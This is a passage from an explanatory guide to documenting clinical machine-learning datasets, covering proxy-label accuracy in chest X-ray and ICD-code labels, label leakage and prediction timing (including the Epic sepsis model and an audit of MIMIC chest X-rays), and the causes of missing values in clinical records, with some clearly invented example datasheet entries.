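A label can therefore be wrong because the program misread the report or because the report described the image incompletely. The documentation for ChestXray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays released in 2017, gave an expected label accuracy above 90%, but that figure covered only the program's reading of reports. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) examined 50 images for each label and judged whether the finding was visible, first by a lenient rule and then by one closer to clinical practice.

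| Label | Predictive value against reports | Against images, lenient | Against images, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | Not given | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema figure reflects a program misreading a word. In 86% of those images, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, not the lung disease. The pneumothorax label is less useful than it looks, because 80% of the positive images included a chest drain. These patients were already being treated, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among images without a drain, the predictive value was 60%. A model could score well on this label by detecting drains, but it would then be of little help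 with the untreated patients who most need it.

Most of the other gaps probably come from how radiologists write. A report may consist of "no change compared to previous", or omit a finding the referring doctor already knows about. Oakden-Rayner suspects that no program can recover good image labels from such reports, however well it reads them.

His own check covered only 50 images per label, so a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. He read the images alone and at reduced contrast, and he didn't know whether a patient had a fever, which the original radiologist might have known. He also checked only positive labels, so the study doesn't measure how many findings the program missed.

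Later datasets changed the labeling method but did less to close the gap between report and image. *CheXpert* (2019), which describes 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, added a third value, "uncertain", for hedged statements. This keeps information that a yes/no label loses, but users have to decide how to handle the uncertain cases, and may do so differently. The dataset's pneumonia label marks images that suggested an infection, since an image alone can't establish the diagnosis.

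*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the makers of PadChest, a Spanish collection, replaced word lists with a neural network. It also warns that most tools label the whole report, so if an examination includes a front and a side view, both images get the label even when only one shows the finding. Language models are the newest tools for reading reports, but their labels still need checking against the images, as the RSNA project by Wei and colleagues showed.

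### When a proxy label is good enough

One reason to use proxy labels is cost. Searle and colleagues estimated that having two coders independently recode every MIMIC-III admission would take about 115 weeks and $316,000, excluding the work of resolving their disagreements. Existing records also cover people who would never volunteer for a study, and Campbell and colleagues note that using records avoids relying on patients' memories. Two teams that apply the same code list to the same files will get the same labels, and the same errors, whereas no two of the Glasgow consultants could be relied on to agree.

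Those errors matter mainly when they are related to the model's inputs. If coders missed 35% of pneumonia cases at random, patients with pneumonia would still be far more likely to have the code than patients without it (65% against 1%). A model could learn to rank patients correctly, though it would underestimate their risk. The errors in the Japanese kidney codes were far from random, because the type of surgery strongly affected who got the code.

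A proxy label is also easier to justify for training than for testing. Oakden-Rayner recommends releasing a smaller test set that experts have labelled by looking at the images. Without one, a model that reproduces the flaws in its training labels will look accurate, since the test labels have the same flaws.

### What to record about a proxy label

Campbell and colleagues want researchers to routinely report the exact codes, their positions on the bill and the source of the data. A datasheet should add the ICD versions and the query or program that produced the label. For labels from reports, it should include the word list or prompt, how uncertain statements were treated, and a check of the labels against the images.

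A chart review, in which clinicians read a sample of records to see who really had the disease, is also essential. The sample has to include enough patients without the label to estimate how many cases the label misses. For *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, reviewers read 40 charts for each of 23 conditions, half from patients with at least one relevant code and half from patients with at least two. To look for missed diagnoses, they drew 50 charts at random from the same pool and checked each for conditions that had not been coded. This design is sensible for estimating predictive value but has too few charts to estimate sensitivity well. In the invented pneumonia data, 50 charts from patients without the code would contain about one missed case.

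Mellhammar and colleagues handled this better by drawing extra records from groups in which missed sepsis was likely, such as patients with an infection code but no sepsis code, and weighting the results to match the population. Reviewers can also disagree. In *Improving the accuracy and precision of disease identification when utilizing EHR data*, reviewers agreed on only 72% of the liver-cancer charts that two of them read, so the datasheet should also report reviewer agreement.

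An invented entry for 40,000 hospital stays between 2013 and 2018:

"A stay has the label 'pneumonia' if the hospital billed any of ICD-9 codes 480–486 or ICD-10 codes J12–J18, in any position. We left out aspiration pneumonia. Professional coders assigned the codes from doctors' notes, and 'possible pneumonia' at discharge counts as pneumonia. The label applies to 5.6% of stays under ICD-9 and 6.3% under ICD-10, and we do not know how much of the rise is real. The query is in the release. Two doctors independently read 800 charts, with a kappa of 0.81, and settled their disagreements by discussion:

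| Group | Stays | Charts read | Pneumonia confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2,400 | 200 | 156 |
| No label, but antibiotics and a chest X-ray | 5,000 | 300 | 45 |
| No label, all others | 32,600 | 300 | 1 |

We estimate a predictive value of 78% and, after weighting, a sensitivity of about 69%. The sensitivity estimate is rough because the last row is based on one patient. Most missed cases were patients admitted for another serious illness. The absence of this label should not be used as evidence that a patient's lungs were clear.

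## When was the label true, and what was known at that time?

The invented entry for pneumonia codes gives the number of correct labels, but not the day of the stay on which each patient had pneumonia. Anyone who wants to predict the disease needs that day, because a prediction is useful only if it is made before the disease occurs and uses only information that existed at the time.

The prediction time is when a model is supposed to make its prediction. The observation window is the period before it, from which the model may take its inputs. The outcome window is the period after it, and the label is positive if the event occurs in that window.

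### One admission on a timeline

Suppose a model predicts, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will develop pneumonia within the next 48 hours. An invented patient arrives on Monday morning with a broken hip:

| Time | Event | Place on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The patient enters the hospital | Observation window opens |
| Tuesday 05:00 | A nurse draws blood | Observation window |
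| Tuesday 06:10 | The laboratory releases a high white-cell count | Observation window, usable |
| Tuesday 07:40 | A nurse measures a temperature of 38.6°C | Observation window, but not yet in the record |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The model makes its prediction | Prediction time |
| Tuesday 08:50 | The nurse enters the temperature and gives its time as 07:40 | Too late to use |
| Tuesday 15:00 | A doctor suspects pneumonia and orders an X-ray and antibiotics | Outcome window |
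| Tuesday 17:30 | A radiologist signs a report that names pneumonia | Outcome window |
| Thursday 08:00 | | Outcome window closes |
| Saturday 11:00 | The patient goes home | After the outcome window |
| The next Wednesday | A coder assigns the code for pneumonia | After the outcome window |

The temperature is timed 07:40 in the file, so a researcher who keeps everything timed before 08:00 will include it. This is a mistake, because a model running in the hospital at 08:00 would not have had it.

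The label also has several possible times. The doctor suspected pneumonia at 15:00 and the radiologist named it at 17:30, but the infection may have begun on Monday night. If so, the patient already had pneumonia at the prediction time, and the model's task was to detect a disease nobody had noticed yet rather than to predict one.

The prediction time also determines which patients are in the data. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, used the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-IV to predict death later in the hospital stay. Of 65,366 first intensive care stays by adults, 31,142 lasted that long. Of the excluded patients, 1,994 had died in intensive care before 48 hours, so the results don't apply to the patients who deteriorate fastest.

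### One event, several times

A single entry in a clinical record can have up to five times:

- Happened: the patient's temperature rises. Usually nobody knows exactly when.
- Measured: a nurse takes the temperature or draws the blood.
- Resulted: the laboratory releases the value. For a blood culture, this can be days after the draw.
- Charted: the time that staff give for the observation when they enter it.
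- Filed: the moment at which the computer system saves the entry.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to select inputs by the filed time, because the other times only approximate when the information became available. That is right for a model that will use the live record. But a researcher studying how a disease develops would rather know when the nurse took the measurement, so a dataset should keep both times.

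Diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV have no timestamps. Each code applies to a whole hospital stay, and coders typically assign it at or after discharge, so Uddin and colleagues excluded codes from their inputs. The problem goes beyond MIMIC. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide for researchers, warns that hospital codes generally don't reflect when doctors established the diagnosis.

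American hospital bills also flag conditions that were present on admission, but Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. The flag records a later judgment that the patient arrived with the disease, which the doctors may not have known at the time.

### How the answer gets into the inputs

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the answer, which makes the model perform better in testing than it would in real use. Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later the patient's heart stops. On the first day, the record contains only the abdominal pain. If the model is given all the codes from the stay, its inputs include "cardiac arrest", which makes the death easy to predict.

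To measure how well such codes predict death in hospital, Ramadan and colleagues trained three standard models using only the codes from the same stay. Of the 422,534 MIMIC-IV stays they used, 2.0% ended in death. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. In the simplest model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, and a code for palliative care by about 98. Brain death was also among the strongest predictors.

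They then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs, even though the documentation for both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV explains where the codes come from.

The 40.2% are studies at risk, and hindsight may have improved some of their results only a little. The review recorded whether a study used codes but not which ones, and Ramadan and colleagues accept that doctors usually know about long-standing conditions such as diabetes from the start. Their experiment doesn't separate these conditions from the fatal events either. Training a fourth model only on codes from earlier stays would have shown how much of the 0.97 came from hindsight.

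Leakage can occur even when none of the inputs look suspicious. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common mistake in which researchers follow septic patients from admission to the onset of sepsis, but follow everyone else to discharge. The two groups' records then differ in length. A model can learn that a patient coming off a ventilator is unlikely to have the label, because only patients without sepsis have records that reach that point.

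Uddin and colleagues found a leak of this kind in their own earlier model, whose inputs included the total length of the stay in intensive care. At 48 hours, the hospital does not know whether the stay will last three days or thirty. Longer stays are associated with a higher risk of death, so the input gave the model useful information from after the prediction time. They removed the input and replaced all their earlier results. They also changed how the model represents vital signs and laboratory tests, so the difference between the old and new scores does not isolate the leak's effect. One of their earlier conclusions, about which part of the design helped, no longer held after the revision.

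### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a score that depends on timing is the sepsis prediction model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which makes the record software of many American hospitals. Version 1 gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The score is meant to warn doctors of sepsis, but its inputs include antibiotics, so it rises when a doctor already suspects sepsis and orders them.

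Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that scores often reached the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate with a blood test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. To measure the effect of this timing, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They evaluated the same model three times, changing only the cutoff after which predictions no longer counted. The strictest cutoff excluded all predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

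| Predictions that counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order that suggests recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, which are not predictions. The middle figure comes from the usual way of testing such a model, but in 85% of the septic stays, doctors had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria.

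The model copying doctors explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. The record also contains less early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders before the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 by the time patients met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues used a simple model that had no information about orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Much of the drop therefore reflects a harder task with less data.

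Using each patient's highest score may matter too. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If all of those hours counted, the patients without sepsis had much more time to reach a high score, which could help explain a result below chance.

Other hospitals found similar problems with version 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the median alert in two county emergency departments came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the model's pooled AUC at 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

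Version 2, released in 2022, is a different kind of model that each hospital system trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Among the septic patients it flagged, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. This is good evidence that version 2 does more than react to what doctors have already ordered. But the test left out 10% to 30% of septic patients, depending on the system, because they met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

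The length of the outcome window also affects how accurate the warnings appear. In those results, a warning counted as correct however long before sepsis it came, and 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now would care more about the second result.

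A timing check can also reveal little if the label's definition uses the same events as the cutoff. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2 did no worse on Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But they had used the culture or the antibiotics to time the onset of Sepsis-3, so this cutoff excluded very little. When they used the first lactate order instead, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found that a lactate cutoff lowered the AUC by at most 0.02, so it is still unclear how much version 2's performance depends on predictions made after clinicians begin testing or treatment.

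A label timed this way can fall hours after doctors would have acted. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Eight cases are few, and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than on a busy ward. Even so, a model that gives four hours' warning of that onset could be three hours late for the decision it is meant to support.

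### An audit of 29,083 chest X-rays

Timing faults can also come from the way a dataset's makers attach labels to patients. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, found such a fault in a published dataset they had already used to compare models. The dataset combines 29,083 chest X-rays of 10,479 MIMIC patients with 11 values from each patient's record, such as age, heart rate and smoking. Each X-ray comes from a different hospital admission and has eight yes/no labels, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, fracture and lung cancer.

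In the first results, models given only the 11 record values beat models given the X-rays on all eight labels. That is odd for a disease such as pneumonia, which doctors diagnose partly from the image. The record values were mostly general measurements, and oxygen saturation was missing for 94% of the X-rays.

Bui and colleagues scored the models by F2, which combines recall and precision but gives more weight to recall:

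F2 = 5 × true positives / (5 × true positives + 4 × missed cases + false alarms)

In the F2 score, a missed case counts four times as much as a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model finds 80 of them with 120 false alarms. Its F2 is 400 / (400 + 80 + 120), or 0.67. A program that answers "yes" for everyone misses nobody but raises 900 false alarms, so its F2 is 500 / 1,400, or 0.36. A useful model has to beat this baseline, which depends on how common the disease is.

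#### What the labels turned out to be

Bui and colleagues retrieved the diagnosis codes for all 75,339 admissions of these patients and found a rule that reproduced all eight labels for 10,477 of the 10,479 patients. The dataset's makers had taken one admission per patient, the last one listed in their file, and searched the titles of its codes for keywords. They had then copied the result to all of the patient's X-rays, some taken years apart.

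As a result, 36.0% of the X-rays have labels from their own admission, 31.9% from an earlier admission, and 32.0% from a later one. Many of the labels from other admissions are still correct, by luck or because the disease is permanent. When Bui and colleagues applied the same rule to each X-ray's own admission, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the X-rays. The share of positive labels that became negative ranged from 13% for lung cancer to 56% for lung infection.

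The keyword search caused separate errors. The dataset labels 315 patients positive for tuberculosis, but only 35 of them (11.1%) had a tuberculosis diagnosis. The others had codes such as a reaction to the tuberculin skin test or a history of the disease. The most frequent match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture". "Lung cancer" matched cancer anywhere in the body, and only 14.4% of the patients with that label had a cancer that began in the lung. The pneumonia label was much more accurate, at 89.5%.

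#### Why the scores were so high

The original comparison split the X-rays at random, so 76.9% of the test images belonged to patients who also had images in the training or validation data. Each of these patients had the same labels and the same 11 record values in both places. Almost no two patients shared the same combination of values, so the combination effectively identified the patient.

Bui and colleagues demonstrated this with a lookup table. For each test image, it finds an earlier image with the same 11 values and copies its labels, or defaults to "no" if there is no match. It learns nothing about disease, yet it scored an F2 of 0.717, against 0.737 for the best models. When they split the test images by whether the patient had appeared before, models using only the record values scored 0.930 on returning patients and 0.322 on new patients, slightly worse than the 0.335 for predicting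 "yes" every time.

The differences in scores between model types fit the same explanation. With the random split, models built from many deep decision trees, which can memorise exact combinations of values, scored up to 0.793, while logistic regression, which can't, scored 0.313. Limiting the trees to three levels reduced one model's score from 0.793 to 0.315.

The usual remedy is patient-level splitting, which puts all of a patient's data in the same set. Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without it, using three sources of labels. These are the F2 scores for models that saw only the record values:

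| Source of the labels | Random split | Patient-level split | Always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, copied across each patient's images | 0.791 | 0.280 | 0.282 |
| Codes from the image's own admission | 0.421 | 0.294 | 0.291 |
| The radiology report on the image | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.370 |

Patient-level splitting removed the false advantage every time. But the advantage was largest by far for the copied labels, so most of it came from the copying. The last row covers a partly different set of findings, so it is only roughly comparable. Splitting does not correct the labels, so the 0.280, though free of the false advantage, still measures performance against labels that often describe another admission.

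Splitting by patient can also fail to separate training data fully from test data. RAD-DINO, one of the image models in the comparison, had already been trained on 96.6% of these X-rays, though without their labels. Bui and colleagues could not determine how much this helped it.

Past diagnoses are fair to use as inputs, but future ones are not. With labels from the right admission, a rule that predicts the diagnosis whenever the patient had it in an earlier admission scored 0.385, higher than any model using the X-rays and the released record values (at most 0.318). A model given the patient's age and earlier diagnoses reached 0.439. Using earlier diagnoses this way assumes that the codes are ready as soon as a stay ends, but coding takes time, and Ramadan and colleagues warn that disputes with insurers can change codes later.

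The audit has limits. Bui and colleagues did not re-extract the laboratory values and vital signs with correct times, so the poor scores for those values don't prove that well-timed ones would be useless. No clinician checked the corrected labels. A code from the right admission still isn't dated within that admission, so a patient with a pneumonia label may have developed the disease a week after the X-ray.

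### What the generic form would have accepted

For this dataset, one line would have answered the generic datasheet's question about labels:

"Yes. Each X-ray has eight yes/no labels, which we derived from the patient's ICD codes."

Every word of that is true. These invented lines, based on the audit's findings, would have exposed the fault:

- "Each patient has one set of labels, from the last admission in our file. We copied it to all of the patient's X-rays. For 64% of X-rays, the labels come from a different admission."
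- "A label is positive if any code title contains the keyword. Of 315 patients positive for tuberculosis, 35 had a diagnosis of it."
- "The 11 record values are also copied across each patient's X-rays and are nearly unique to the patient. Keep all of a patient's X-rays in the same set."

The dataset's makers might not have known the percentages, since Bui and colleagues had to reconstruct them. But being asked "From which admission does each label come?" would have prompted the makers to check. Even without the percentages, the answer "the last one listed" would have been a warning to users.

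### A timing error that hardly mattered

Some timing errors make almost no difference. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records from Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts. The inputs included the type of each clinical note, such as an operative note, but not its text. Each note was dated by the time of the service it described, which for 10.15% of notes was before anyone had created the note. The model's inputs could therefore include a note's type before the note existed.

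Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of moving every note to the time when staff filed its first version. A simpler comparison model's average AUC over 44 prediction tasks fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about as much as it varies when the same model is trained twice. With three rarer tasks included, 24 scores fell, 21 rose and 2 stayed the same. Lyu and colleagues kept the original times.

That decision was reasonable for their data, but the result doesn't apply to notes with text. A note containing "intubated at 14:00" reveals far more than the fact that someone wrote a note. The test also used the comparison model, not TWICE. For one patient whose predicted risk of ventilation rose sharply, leaving out a single operative note lowered TWICE's prediction by 32 percentage points, so TWICE may depend more on notes than the comparison model does.

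Lyu and colleagues dated diagnosis codes to the time of discharge, so no prediction made during the stay could use them.

### What to record about time

The maker of a general dataset such as MIMIC-IV can state when each kind of information became available, but not the prediction time, because each user will choose a different one. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that papers include a short "variable availability statement", which names the source of each group of variables and the assumptions about its timing. This statement would also suit a datasheet. A dataset released for one fixed task should also give the prediction time, both windows and the patients these exclude.

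An invented entry for the 40,000 hospital stays with a pneumonia label:

| Information | Time in the file | Available to a model from |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Measured and filed | Filed time, a median of 25 minutes after measurement |
| Laboratory results | Sample drawn and result released | Release of the result |
| Notes | Service described and first version filed | Filing of the first version. For 8% of notes, the service time is over 12 hours earlier. |
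| Diagnosis codes | None | Up to 30 days after discharge. Do not use them to predict anything in the same stay. |
| Smoking status | None; one value per patient, from the latest stay | The end of the latest stay. Do not use it for earlier stays. |

- Time of the label: "'Pneumonia' applies to the whole stay and has no time of its own. We also give the first antibiotic order, which exists for 2,310 of the 2,400 stays with the label. It marks when doctors began treatment for some infection, which was not always pneumonia."
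- Source of the label: "Each label comes from the codes of the same stay. We copied no labels between stays."
- Patients and split: "The 40,000 stays belong to 29,500 patients. The released split keeps all of a patient's stays in one set. Patients with at least one positive stay: 1,480 in training, 210 in validation and 420 in test."
- Check for leakage: "A lookup table that copies the label of the training stay with the most similar inputs does no better on the test set than answering 'yes' every time."

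## What does an empty field in a clinical record mean?

A datasheet can record when each laboratory result became available, but most patients have no result for most tests. Doctors order the tests they consider useful, and the others are left blank in the data. The generic datasheet includes a question about why information is missing, but an answer such as "because nobody ordered the test" covers only one of several reasons, each with different consequences for a user.

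### Six reasons for a blank

Suppose a patient's lactate field is empty. At least six different things could have happened:

| What happened | Example | Where the dataset's maker could check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the test | The patient looked well | The ordering system has no order |
| A doctor ordered it, but nobody did it | The patient died or went home first | There is an order but no sample |
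| Another provider did it | A different hospital tested the patient that morning | Perhaps a mention in the notes |
| The laboratory did it, but the result never reached the file | An outside laboratory sent the result on paper | There is a sample but no result |
| The field does not exist in that setting | The ward does not use the intensive-care charting system | The hospital's own system documentation |
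| Somebody removed the value | De-identification deleted it | The record of what de-identification changed |

The hospital can often tell these cases apart by comparing orders, samples and results. A user who receives only the results cannot.

Some missing values look like recorded data. In a vaccination column, a zero may mean that the patient is unvaccinated or that nobody recorded a vaccination. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022), a study of models moved between settings whose data have different gaps, warns that users can't count on having a marker that distinguishes the two.

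### Structural and incidental missingness

Imanov and colleagues recommend reporting structural and incidental missingness separately. Missingness is structural if the field doesn't exist for a given type of note or setting, and incidental if the field exists but nobody filled it in.

Many vital signs are missing from MIMIC-IV because of how the dataset is structured, not because of any doctor's decision. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a study of heart-failure patients, found vital signs consistently available only for stays in intensive care, which made up a quarter of the hospitalisations in its cohort. A separate emergency-department module has more vital signs but covers a shorter period. The researchers needed blood pressure and heart rate, so they excluded patients without them, which probably left a sicker group than heart-failure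 patients in general.

Counting structural blanks as gaps can also make a dataset look much worse than it is. In the German transplant registry, different laboratory tests use different sets of columns, so every row has cells that nobody was supposed to fill. *Initial data analysis of the national German transplantation registry* (2026) therefore advises researchers to separate the types of test before analysing the data or filling any gaps.

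A blank left by a test that nobody ordered is hard to classify under this scheme. It is incidental under the definition from Imanov and colleagues, although nobody forgot anything. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, call the same blank "structurally undefined", because without a blood sample no result ever existed. They accept that the patient still had a blood lactate level, and that the usual theory of missing data applies to that level. Since the two papers use "structural" differently, a datasheet should list "not ordered" as a separate reason.

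Shahin and colleagues also point out a problem with codes for missing results. If a hospital stores −1 wherever nobody measured lactate, the lactate column records whether doctors ordered the test as well as the result. A model may then appear to have learned from lactate levels when it has only learned which patients doctors were worried enough to test.

### Rubin's three classes

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a blank depends on, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. In the table, O stands for everything the dataset records about a patient and V for the value that is or would have been in the field. The examples follow *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025).

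| Class | Condition | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(blank given O and V) = P(blank) | A technician forgets to enter a result, for reasons unrelated to the patient |
| Missing at random, given what is observed | P(blank given O and V) = P(blank given O) | Whether staff record a patient's height depends only on weight and sex, which are in the data |
| Missing not at random | P(blank given O and V) still depends on V | A doctor doesn't order lactate because the patient looks well and the result would probably be normal |

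The name of the second class, "missing at random", is misleading because these blanks can follow a deliberate rule. For example, a hospital might measure lactate in everyone with a temperature above 38.5°C and in a randomly chosen tenth of the other patients. If the temperatures are in the data, a researcher can correct for the rule by counting each tested patient without such a fever ten times.

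The lactate example belongs in the third class only if the doctor relied on something outside the data, such as the colour of the patient's skin. If the doctor relied only on the recorded heart rate and blood pressure, it belongs in the second class. The same applies to HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) notes that doctors tend to order it when they suspect diabetes, so patients with high values are more likely to have a result.

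### Why the data cannot settle the class

A researcher can often rule out the first class. For instance, if patients without a lactate result are younger than those with one, the blanks are not completely random. But the researcher can't tell the second class from the third using the data alone, because the difference depends on the missing values.

Take 500 invented patients with identical recorded vital signs. Doctors measured lactate in 100 of them, and 30 had a high result. Two accounts of the other 400 fit the data equally well:

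- The doctors chose whom to test without any further information about lactate. About 30% of the untested patients would then have high lactate too, or 120 people, for a total of 150.
- The doctors tested the patients who looked ill. Perhaps only 5% of the others have high lactate, or 20 people, for a total of 50.

The file is the same in both cases, and adding a million more patients chosen in the same way would not help tell them apart. Shahin and colleagues prove more generally that if the decision to order a test can depend on the level it measures, nobody can recover the levels of untested patients from the data without further assumptions.

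The missing evidence has to come from outside the dataset. A hospital could test a random sample of the patients its doctors had not tested. More cheaply, it could describe how its doctors decide whom to test, including any protocol that requires the test and whether the dataset contains the information they rely on. Only the dataset's maker can easily supply that description, so it belongs in the datasheet.

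The class matters less for some uses than for others. Digitale and colleagues deleted values from the records of 886 children in intensive care in ways that imitated all three classes, then trained models to predict when a child could come off a ventilator. The amount of missing data affected the predictions more than the class did, though they trained and tested their models at one hospital. The class matters more to a researcher who wants to know how common high lactate is, as in the example above, and who can be wrong by a factor of three.

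### What an order reveals

Informative missingness means that blank fields themselves carry information about the patient or the care given. The best-known evidence comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which covers 669,452 patients who had contact with Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston between July 2005 and July 2006. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that period ended.

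In their first experiment, Agniel and colleagues ignored the test results and checked only whether having each of 272 common laboratory tests was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. It was for 233 of them (86%). For 211 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to have died, and some of the strongest associations were for blood gases. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests from routine check-ups, they were more likely to be alive. An empty field can therefore be associated with better or worse survival, depending on the test.

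The second experiment compared a test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and, for patients who had the test twice, the time between the two. The white blood cell count, which often rises with infection, shows why timing matters. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones.

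Agniel and colleagues found that among patients who had the same test at least twice, timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). The interval between tests was often the best predictor. The 174 tests exclude 36 for which neither timing nor result helped predict survival. If these are included, timing was the better predictor for 56% of tests. When the analysis used only one test per patient, timing and result performed about equally well. The result, or a flag marking it as high or low, was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday was best for 118. For lactate, the result predicted survival better than the timing, and the two together predicted it best.

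These models were deliberately simple, using one type of test and three facts about the patient. The hour of a test partly reflects whether the patient was staying in the hospital, though adjusting for this did not remove the whole effect. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day. The data are now 20 years old and come from one city, so the exact percentages may not apply today or in other places.

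More recent data also show that sicker patients tend to have fuller records. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) used data from 297,861 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. Measurements of albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1% of those who later developed functional impairment and 51.4% of those who did not.

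*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* points out that people who use these drugs often have fragmented care, so a missing cholesterol test may mean that they have lost touch with preventive medicine and should not be read as a sign of low risk. A model trained mostly on patients with regular care could make that mistake.

### When the hospital starts testing everyone

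A model can predict well from empty fields until the hospital changes its testing practices. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, doctors measure lactate in 200, of whom 40 die. Of the 800 without a measurement, 16 die. The risk of death is therefore 20% with a measurement and 2% without.

Suppose a model uses only whether a patient has a lactate result, and predicts a 20% risk of death for patients who have one and 2% for everyone else. Its predictions match the death rates in both groups, and its AUC is 0.77, although its inputs don't include lactate levels. The information comes from the doctors, who ordered the test for patients they were worried about.

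The hospital then decides to measure lactate in every patient. Assume that the same kinds of patients arrive and that the extra tests don't change anyone's treatment:

| | Patients | Deaths the model predicts | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: lactate measured | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Before: lactate blank | 800 | 16 | 16 |
| After: lactate measured | 1,000 | 200 | 56 |

The model now predicts more than three times as many deaths as occur. It also predicts the same risk for every patient, so its AUC falls to 0.50 and it can no longer help a doctor decide whom to see first. The patients are no sicker than before, and the laboratory results are all correct.

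Using the actual lactate levels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose that 100 of the original 200 results were normal and 8 of those patients died, so the model learns that a normal lactate means an 8% risk. Of the 800 newly tested patients, 760 have a normal result and 10 of them die. In total, 18 of the 860 patients with normal lactate die, or about 2%, but the model predicts 69 deaths because it learned the risk from patients who were ill enough to worry a doctor.

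Shahin and colleagues note that hospitals already run some tests, such as a full blood count, at nearly every admission. Blanks in those columns are little evidence of what a doctor suspected. If a datasheet separated routine tests from selective ones, developers could see which columns are most exposed to this kind of change.

### Should a model use the blanks?

Researchers disagree about whether to give models this information. The simplest way to provide it is to add a missingness indicator, a column that is 1 if the value is blank and 0 if it is present.

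Indicators for missing values often improve results on data from the same source as the training data. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, they raised the AUC of three models from 0.754 to 0.841, from 0.740 to 0.836 and from 0.797 to 0.822. The useful indicators included those for AFP and PIVKA-II, two markers of liver cancer. Doctors often check for liver cancer in patients they already know or suspect to have cirrhosis, so the models may have learned partly from the doctors' diagnosis. The Epic sepsis model had a similar problem when it used antibiotic orders.

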